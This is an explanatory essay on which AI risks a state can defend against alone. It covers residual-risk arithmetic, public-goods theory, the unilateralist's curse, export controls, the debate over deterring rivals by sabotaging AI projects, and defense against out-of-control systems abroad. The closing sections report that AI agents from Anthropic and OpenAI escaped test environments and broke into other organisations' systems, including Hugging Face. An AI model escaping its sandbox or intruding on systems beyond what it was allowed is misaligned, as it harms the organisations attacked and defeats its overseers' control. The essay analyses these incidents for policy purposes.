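# AI risks that one party's defenses cannot reach on their own

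## What a party can defend against without anyone's agreement

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) creates dangers that cross borders. States and companies can protect themselves against some of these dangers alone, but against others only if someone else acts too. For example, a country can patch its own hospitals' computers without asking anyone, but it cannot make another country test an AI model before releasing it.

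Researchers disagree about how much a country can do on its own. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergencies in which people can no longer stop an AI system, calls measures for withstanding such emergencies "highly tractable". They require neither a slowdown in AI development, which is politically contentious, nor a technical solution for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) instead stresses that it is hard to constrain AI with one country's rules, yet no country can stay unaffected by it. These claims may both be true, since rules apply to how people build and release AI, while emergency preparations address the effects once they arrive.

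A country that has done everything it can at home may still be exposed to four dangers. A rival state may deploy an unsafe system, and the damage may spread beyond its borders. People in another country may lose the ability to correct or stop a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. An attacker may use AI against infrastructure that many countries share. And race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work to keep rivals from getting ahead, may push developers everywhere to take risks they would rather avoid.

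A party here is a state, or sometimes a company, that makes its own decisions about AI and its own defense. A unilateral defense is a protective measure that a party can take without any other party's agreement.

### The steps from a decision to a harm

A company abroad might build a model that is good at finding flaws in software and publish its trained parameters. Anyone could then download this open-weight model, and the company could not recall it. A criminal group might use it to break into hospital networks in a second country. Wards there would lose their patient records, and the hospitals would spend weeks restoring them.

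| Step | In the hospital case | What the hospitals' country can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | A foreign company funds the model | Almost nothing, unless the country controls a scarce input such as chips |
| Training | The company trains the model | Almost nothing |
| Deployment | The company publishes the model | Ban it at home, which does not stop criminals abroad |
| Spread | Criminals download the model and probe networks | Monitor its own networks, block intrusions, threaten punishment |
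| Impact | Wards lose patient records | Patch and divide networks beforehand, keep paper procedures ready |
| Recovery | Hospitals restore their systems | Rebuild from offline backups, draw on stocks of spare equipment |

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar chain and divides it at about the same place. The paper uses the term "capability-modifying" for measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them. Everything further along the chain is adaptation, which takes the available AI as given and tries to reduce the harm. The paper's example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognise such emails and restrict access to sensitive files. It can also plant false documents so that a thief who gets in learns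 less.

Bernardi and colleagues base their case for adaptation partly on the falling cost of training AI models. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another firm offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used. As a given system gets cheaper to build, more of the decisions to build it are made outside any single government's jurisdiction.

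A state that controls a scarce input, such as advanced chips, has some influence over those decisions because it can refuse to sell. The World Internet Conference's report argues that export controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may erode the technological lead of the countries that impose them. Its writing group came largely from institutions in Beijing, a target of such controls, so its judgment is hardly neutral. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points to a more basic difficulty: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so a state that wants to cut off supply will usually need other suppliers to join in.

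After deployment, a party has more options, and most are familiar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists regular searches for software weaknesses, so that owners can patch them before an attack. It also lists network segmentation, which lets operators cut off an infected part of a network while the rest keeps running, and offline backups, which let a hospital rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. Against biological attacks, it lists early detection networks and stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment. Bernardi and colleagues add backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid.

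Some defenses on such lists depend partly on other parties. Suppliers that screen orders for synthetic DNA can flag dangerous sequences before making them, but a domestic law requiring screening does not bind suppliers abroad.

It is uncertain how well these defenses would work against AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its examples from risks that did not involve AI, and finds little concrete evidence that such defenses are effective in an AI context. A hospital that has recovered from ordinary ransomware has good reason to trust its backups, but less reason to assume that an AI-run attack would leave it as much time to respond. Defenses also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations relatively quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work, and flights remained delayed.

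A government can also prepare for the damage that its own emergency measures would do. To contain an AI system that has escaped control, it might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if their society can withstand it. For example, a country could switch off its network with less harm if its hospitals could work without it for a week.

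Blocking one pathway to harm can make defense look easier than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from only one pathway, so an estimate of overall risk must also include alternative routes and shared weaknesses. For example, a country that protects its hospitals against one method of attack still needs a defense against the next.

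### Reach and residual risk

A defense reaches a danger if it can bring the party's own expected loss down to a tolerable level whatever others do. Residual risk is the expected loss that remains after a party has done all it can alone. For a danger that begins abroad, a simple model is:

residual risk = chance that the event starts elsewhere × chance that it gets through the defense × loss if it does

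Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), use a product of the same form, p = c × g × e, for the probability of extinction from a given risk. In this formula, c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone. Halving any factor also halves p, so they advise comparing how many times a given budget could halve each one. A probability close to 100% is often hard to halve, and money spent on it may achieve little.

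Their calculation is for humanity as a whole, which can in principle work on every factor. A single party can work on fewer of them. As an invented example, suppose a country faces a 20% chance, over ten years, that somebody abroad launches an AI-run attack on its hospitals. The attack would have a 50% chance of getting through and would then cost $40 billion, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $40 billion, or $4 billion. Patching and segmentation lower the chance of getting through to 10%, and backups lower the loss to $10 billion. The residual risk is then 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $0.2 billion.

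Suppose the country can tolerate an expected loss of $1.5 billion. The defense then reaches the danger whatever others do, because even if an attack is certain, the expected loss is only 1 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion.

A second example, also with invented numbers, is a system that escapes control abroad. If the chance of an escape is 5%, the chance that its effects get through the defenses at home is 80%, and the loss would be $2,000 billion, the expected loss is $80 billion. A great deal of work at home halves the chance of the effects getting through to 40%, which leaves an expected loss of $40 billion. To reduce that to $1.5 billion with the same defense, the chance of an escape would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%, and only the people building such systems can lower it. If a race among them instead doubles the chance to 10%, the expected loss returns to $80 billion, canceling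 the reduction the defender achieved.

In both cases the defender controls the chance that an event gets through and, to a degree, the size of the loss, but not whether the event starts. The model leaves out a good deal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside interactions between layers of defense, and an attack that gets through might also destroy the backups meant to limit the loss. Readers can substitute other numbers without changing the model's structure.

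An important exception to the defender's lack of control is a deliberate attack, which a strong defense can deter. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models a contest in which a system's chance of surviving depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d. The defender gains v if the system works, and the attacker gains w if it fails. When c/v is smaller than d/w, meaning the defender's cost is lower relative to its potential gain than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. When c/v is larger, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

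Threats of punishment may also discourage an attacker, if the victim can tell who attacked. Neither method does much to prevent an accident, because a laboratory that misjudges its own model has not considered another country's defenses or threats.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The reasoning so far treats each party's defense separately, but several parties' efforts often combine into a single level of protection. In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways this can happen, which Varian illustrates with city walls. If the strength of a wall depends on the total labour of its builders, protection is the sum of their efforts. If the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, protection equals the smallest effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, protection equals the largest effort.

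Greenhouse gas emissions are the usual example of a problem where the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Each country's cuts help a little, but each would rather leave the cutting to others.

Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link protection with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each owner builds a dike along a stretch of the coast. If three owners build to three metres and the fourth to one metre, the sea floods the whole island as soon as it rises above one metre, so the extra two metres on the other stretches are wasted. The least careful participant sets the level of protection for everyone. In Varian's version, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is. When parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose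 costs are very high. If one careless release of an AI system could harm everyone, the falling cost of training raises the risk in the same way, by allowing more parties to build such systems.

Weakest-link problems have the advantage that no party can free-ride on the others. Michael Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a textbook game in which two owners each decide whether to build a dike. Building costs an owner 1, and each owner receives a benefit of 2 only if both build. An owner who expects the neighbour to build gains 1 by building too, while an owner who expects the neighbour not to build would lose 1 by building, and so doesn't. Each owner needs confidence that the other will build, which is easier to supply than a reason to forgo a free ride. The eradication of smallpox also depended on every country. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred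 in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would have survived if health workers there had failed to contain it.

The level of best-shot protection depends on the single most successful effort, so one party can supply it for all. The standard example is asteroid deflection, which Scott Barrett uses in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The commentary *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in Resources, describes a case in which astronomers discover that a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years, and one successful mission would turn it aside. A single country with the means would find the mission worth paying for even if nobody else contributed. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, adds that without coordination even best-shot goods tend to be undersupplied, because the leaders of each capable country would prefer another country to pay.

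AI safety includes more than one type of problem. Katja Grace's *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016) applies Barrett's scheme to AI that vastly surpasses human abilities. The technical work of making such a system safe resembles asteroid defense, since one country might find it worth doing alone. Refraining from a race, or from seizing the benefits of such a system, belongs with nuclear non-proliferation in the category Barrett calls mutual restraint, where protection depends on countries not doing something. One successful team is enough to discover how to train a safe system, but everyone capable of building a dangerous one has to use the discovery. Solving the best-shot problem in research can therefore leave a weakest-link problem in practice.

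In response to the story of Anarchia, Brooks argues that a careful party can protect itself among careless ones, because a worried owner can build a dike around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. In his example, two owners share a square island equally. Protecting one owner's coast takes two side-lengths of dike, and the inner wall adds a third. The worried owner therefore pays half as much again and stays dry whatever the neighbour does. If the neighbour then builds too, using the inner wall for free, they have built five side-lengths in total, where a joint dike around the coast would have needed four. Either owner can stay dry without cooperating, but cooperation would save them a fifth of the total cost.

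A party can defend against a danger on its own if it can build defenses within its own systems at a price it is willing to pay, even if cooperation would be cheaper. It can probably do this for hospital networks. Segmentation and offline backups work whether or not other countries protect their own hospitals, and an agreement to share information about software flaws would mainly save money and time.

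In other cases, a party may be able to defend itself alone only in theory. A country could cut its networks off from the rest of the world to keep out a dangerous system, but few economies could bear that for long, and it would not stop every physical effect of a disaster abroad. What a party can defend against alone therefore changes with budgets and technology. It also depends on the size of the loss, because a defense that fails one time in ten may be good enough against a ransomware attack but far from good enough against a catastrophe.

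### What experts expect to remain after mitigation

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses.

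The experts did this for two scenarios. If organisations and governments simply continued their existing practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks, five still stood above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities in AI systems, at 12% (down from about 22%)
- weapons and cyberattacks, at 12% (down from 21%)
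- environmental harm, at 12%
- centralization of power, at 11% (down from 18%)
- inequality and unemployment, at 11%

All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance. The chance was 9% for misaligned AI and 7% for competitive dynamics, the study's category for AI races.

These figures are a panel's estimates, and there are reasons to think they run high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. The financial threshold is also fairly low for something called a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths. The panel's percentages also cannot be added together, because the same disaster could count under several headings.

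The study also did not cover what one country could achieve alone. Its mitigation scenario assumes that governments and organisations in general make an effort, but describes this in only one sentence, so each expert had to imagine the details. If a country's rivals made no such effort, it would presumably face a more dangerous world than the scenario describes, although a well-defended country might suffer less than the worldwide figures suggest.

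The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. The experts who expected that improvement were probably thinking of measures that bind several competitors at once, because patches, stockpiles and backups do little to make a developer less afraid of losing a race.

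## A rival state's decision to deploy an unsafe system

While another state is deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system, there is no failure yet for a patch, a backup or a stockpile to stop. The decision depends on what that state's officials and engineers believe and what they stand to gain. The formula for residual risk accounts for this decision in its first factor, the chance that the event starts elsewhere.

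### How a decision can be reckless without malice

Here, a deployment is reckless if its expected harm to everyone outweighs its expected benefit to everyone. A government can make such a decision while doing its best for its own citizens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state expects to gain $300 billion by deploying a system early. Doing so carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion, a fifth of it at home. The state's own expected loss is 5% of $2 trillion, or $100 billion, which is less than its expected gain, so the government goes ahead. The rest of the world gains little and bears an expected loss of $400 billion.

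The government may also misjudge the risk. If the true chance of an accident is 20%, its own expected loss is $400 billion, and it should hold back even out of self-interest. But it will still deploy if it believes the chance is 5%. Better safety research could correct this error. It would not help in the first case, where the government judges the risk correctly but other people bear most of the loss.

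Governments may also differ in how much risk they accept. Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite this threshold and fear that officials racing a rival might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI system.

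### The most optimistic party decides

Even if every government cared equally about the whole world, they would still deploy risky AI systems too often. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member wants the best for all and judges the action independently. Some overestimate its value and some underestimate it, but it goes ahead if just one member thinks it worthwhile. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the object is worth.

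If each of N parties has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's main example, no party is selfish or biased. The action has a true value of −1, and each party's estimate is off by a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A party acting alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party goes ahead is about 50% with four parties and about 58% with five.

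Bostrom and colleagues also give historical cases. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin. He imported a dozen or two for hunting in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

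The same formula gives a rough idea of how much one state's caution reduces the risk. If five states each have an independent 5% chance per year of a reckless deployment, the chance of at least one such deployment is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If one state becomes perfectly careful, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%, so eliminating its own risk removes less than a fifth of the total. Over ten years, its perfect record would lower the chance from 92% to 87%. If all five states instead halved their risk, the yearly chance would fall to about 12%.

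These numbers are illustrative and depend on the states' risks being equal and independent. States that rely on the same flawed safety test would tend to fail together, which would bring the total closer to 5%. The risk may also be concentrated in one state. If one state has a 20% risk and the other four have 1% each, the yearly total is again about 23%, but persuading the reckless state to be as careful as the others would lower it to 5%. Reducing the total would then depend largely on whether outsiders can influence that state's government.

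Bostrom and colleagues suggest that parties who know they are in this position should demand more evidence before acting. Under one set of assumptions, each of four parties should act only if its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. This rule requires no communication, but each party needs a rough idea of how many others there are, and all of them have to apply it. A state that applies it alone becomes the careful one in the example above.

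The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* questions whether unilateral action is a problem, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. In their model, somebody will also almost certainly be willing to take a beneficial action, even if some parties are too cautious. This seems a good reason to let people publish unpopular ideas, but a weaker one for letting them release something that nobody can take back. The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent. For example, the most pessimistic state can block a treaty that every state must ratify.

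### Persuasion, chips and market access

A party can try to make a foreign deployment safer, or prevent it, without the other state's consent. It can share what it knows, withhold chips, close its market, sabotage the project or attack it. Most of these are influence or coercion rather than defense, because they work only if the other government reacts as hoped. Withholding chips and sabotage depend less on that reaction because they can take away the ability to build a system, but a determined state can often regain it.

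Of the ways to influence a rival's decision, persuasion takes the fewest resources. A country can publish its safety research, send its test results to a rival and explain why it considers a type of system dangerous. This may be enough if the rival has simply underestimated the risk. Bostrom and colleagues note that the parties may not know who else is able to act, that the relevant facts may be dangerous to share, and that people often still disagree after seeing and discussing the same evidence. A rival may also suspect that a warning from the leading country is meant to slow it down. Persuasion on safety gives a government little reason to hold back if it already understands the risk and expects others to bear most of it.

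Export controls on advanced chips can limit what a rival is able to build. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to build a model and its performance on standard tests. Officials can also count and track chips, which they cannot do with ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that record where each chip is, inspections of data centres, and chips that verify their surroundings and lock themselves if someone tampers with them.

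The controls mainly target terrorist groups and small pariah states. Against these, they could help a good deal, partly by limiting how many parties can make a reckless decision. In the example above, a sixth state with the same 5% risk would raise the yearly total from 23% to 26%. A great power is harder to stop because it already owns many chips, may be able to make its own, and can obtain others through middlemen in third countries. In April 2025, when some American controls were already in place, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. Controls also don't make the rival more careful, and a developer short of chips may even use less of its computing for safety tests.

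A large market gives its government some power over foreign companies. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Union's AI Act now lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

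These incidents happened during testing, when there may be no product to keep off the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. The fine may also be too small to deter a company. One with a turnover of $50 billion would risk at most $1.5 billion, which it might accept in order to lead the industry. Losing all its European customers would hurt far more, but only if the company wants them, and this threat would not affect a military programme, which has no customers.

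### Deterrence by sabotage

A state can also threaten to sabotage a foreign project. Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this threat, naming it after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The strategy concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a rival builds such a system, it may be able to dominate all other states, or it may lose control of the system and put every state's survival in danger. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

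The authors describe a series of steps, each more severe than the last:

1. Espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt training data or model parameters, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or on the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

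Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so developers may mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary failure. Later steps in the escalation are more visible. If both sides know the order of the steps in advance, a government is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and it has several chances to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, whether or not governments have noticed. The largest data centres stand above ground, where nobody can currently protect them from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, so the threat takes effect without a treaty.

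Keeping it stable is harder, because each side has to know that the other is ready to act, and leaders have to weigh costs and benefits reasonably well. States also need to keep large numbers of chips away from extremists, who might not respond to threats. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people. They also have to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. One proposal is to use inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

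For the threat of sabotage to deter a rival state from deploying an unsafe system, the rival's AI projects have to remain vulnerable to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, because a side that felt protected might have been tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to reach similar understandings not to fortify their data centers.

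*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. It describes a hypothetical AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and exists in 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.

### Doubts about the threat

Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear line that nobody may cross, an attack that everyone can see coming and a response that almost certainly succeeds. They conclude that deterrence by sabotage lacks four of the seven and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison is wrong because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state threatening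 sabotage would act before the danger arrives. Such a state does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and its threat can deter even if nobody could tell who carried it out. This seems right, but a threat of early action must still be aimed at something the other side can recognise and be likely to work.

A government can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), written by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that fully automated research is too late a trigger, because it may lead to a decisive advantage before a rival can respond. An earlier trigger would be hard to define because better programming skills also make a model better at AI research, and developers can improve a model considerably after training it. Inspections would help, but Abecassis sees a circular problem in using the threat of sabotage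 to obtain them, since a state would have to threaten a response to activities it cannot observe until the inspections begin.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give an automated research effort months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They add that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. However, an attack that shuts down a power grid is visible, while the automation of research may not be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of this automation have arguably begun, since AI agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. A rival government would have to decide which further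 step in this gradual process justified an attack.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers can restart training from the last good copy of a model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In strategy games he has taken part in, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, consider today's AI projects highly exposed to sabotage because they need enormous data centres, have lax security and depend on fragile supply chains. Protecting them would take time and money that a state could otherwise spend on research.

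If sabotage only delays a project, it may still be useful to a country that needs more time. It is less useful as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation, that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Such a state may as well try. For example, suppose that success would be worth $1,000 billion to a government and the attempt costs $100 billion. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, the expected gain from trying is:

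(1 − s) × $1,000 billion − $100 billion

A rival can expect to gain from attempting the project unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of success. If any attempt also brought a further punishment costing the rival $400 billion, sabotage would need to succeed only half the time to deter it. Abecassis expects this to draw states towards such punishments, which carry a much higher risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage can help even if it does not stop the project, by pushing a rival towards less dangerous methods and forcing it to spend money on protection.

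The risk of war also makes the threat less believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats an argument from his essay with Rehman and Mueller that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each side would also watch the other so suspiciously that they could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

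Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming their proposal for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states would fear one another's projects anyway, and that an agreed order of escalation and regular inspections would make that fear less dangerous. They regard a bid for complete dominance as the real act of aggression, and sabotaging it as self-defense. Their reply has some force, because states without a planned response may well improvise one. But a declared policy of attacking dangerous projects gives every state a reason to hide its own, which would make the policy harder to carry out.

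Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with ordinary defense. A country would normally secure its data centres and guard its models against theft. Mazarr wants it to do this, and proposes combining promises not to attack with hidden, dispersed and fortified AI facilities and a society that can withstand disruption. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise hope to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that those who favour deterrence by sabotage should instead leave out some security measures, so that rivals can see what is happening and disrupt it. These gaps might also let a criminal group steal the model.

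The disagreement depends partly on how fast AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would gain complete dominance at any single moment. Rivals would then have little reason for drastic sabotage. They would have a much stronger motive if a small lead could grow into an overwhelming one within months, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

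Delaney estimates how likely events are to follow the pattern that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements and could easily be wrong, but even if each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all three happening would be only 51%.

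Many reckless deployments would not provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the threat of sabotage for attempts to gain dominance and want to spare everyday AI services. A company that carelessly publishes a model with strong hacking skills is not attempting to dominate anyone, and few governments would bomb a data centre to stop it. Most countries also lack the means to sabotage a great power's project or could not withstand the retaliation. Even for countries capable of both, the more stable versions of the policy depend on inspections and shared rules, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as steps towards enforceable agreements.

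### Preventive attack

A preventive attack aims to destroy a threat before it fully forms. States have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. After the Second World War, Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but did not attack.

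Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and could not be sure that an attack would eliminate the programme. The two leading countries also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, citing, among other sources, a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage of AI projects to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

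Still, Rendall and colleagues do not rule it out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance of power shift. A government might take a similar risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan is a likely place for such a crisis to begin, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China disputes its status.

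Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its real capabilities. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. Mueller, another contributor, adds that a government might attack because it wrongly expected AI to make this possible. He writes that a country can discourage such an attack by protecting its AI facilities so that an attack seems likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, or offering reassurance and benefits that make peace more attractive. Threatening retaliation works poorly against cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations because they may be hard to trace.

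A preventive attack would also do little to reduce the overall risk of a reckless deployment. In the earlier example with five equally risky states, permanently ending one state's programme would lower the yearly chance of such a deployment from 23% to 19%, the same as if that state had become perfectly careful, provided the other four did not react. If the attack frightened them into moving faster, and each one's yearly risk rose from 5% to 7%, the total would be about 25%, higher than before the attack.

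## Out-of-control AI systems built in another country

If persuasion, chip controls and threats all fail to stop a reckless project abroad, its developer may lose control of the system. Once that happens, the first factor in the residual risk formula, the chance that the event starts elsewhere, is 100%. Other countries can still reduce the chance that the effects reach them and the loss if they do.

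### What an outside defender lacks and what it has

Suppose a developer in one country loses control of an AI system, and copies of it start breaking into companies in a second country. The second country's security teams see strange logins and missing files. They do not have the model, so they cannot study its weaknesses or test their defenses against it. They also lack its logs, which record what the system has done and often its reasoning. From the logs, they might learn what the system is trying to do and which other networks it has entered.

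The defenders cannot switch the system off either. If it still runs in its developer's data centre, somebody there has to shut it down. If it has copied itself to rented or stolen computers in many countries, nobody can stop it in one step. Sabotaging the data centre would risk war and leave any copies elsewhere running.

An early warning from the developer would help, but the developer may stay silent out of embarrassment or secrecy, or may not know what has happened. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It had taken about seven months to notice this case, despite having access to its own logs and good reason to check them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment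 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later scan of about 481 million records found no others of similar or worse severity.

The defender controls its own networks. It knows how they fit together, which an intruder has to work out, and it can disconnect parts of them without anyone else's permission. It can use its own AI systems to look for weaknesses before an attack and to read millions of log entries during one. It can also run defensive AI on its share of the world's computing power, and a government that requires data centres to check their customers can make it harder for an escaped system to run there.

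### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing where the agents came from. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol (since released) and a more capable research model. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the isolation failed.

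Although both companies have American roots, Hugging Face started out in much the same position as a defender in another country. The following dates come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents gain access to the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
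| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 23 | OpenAI has shut down work involving this family of research models and locked away their parameters |
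| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |

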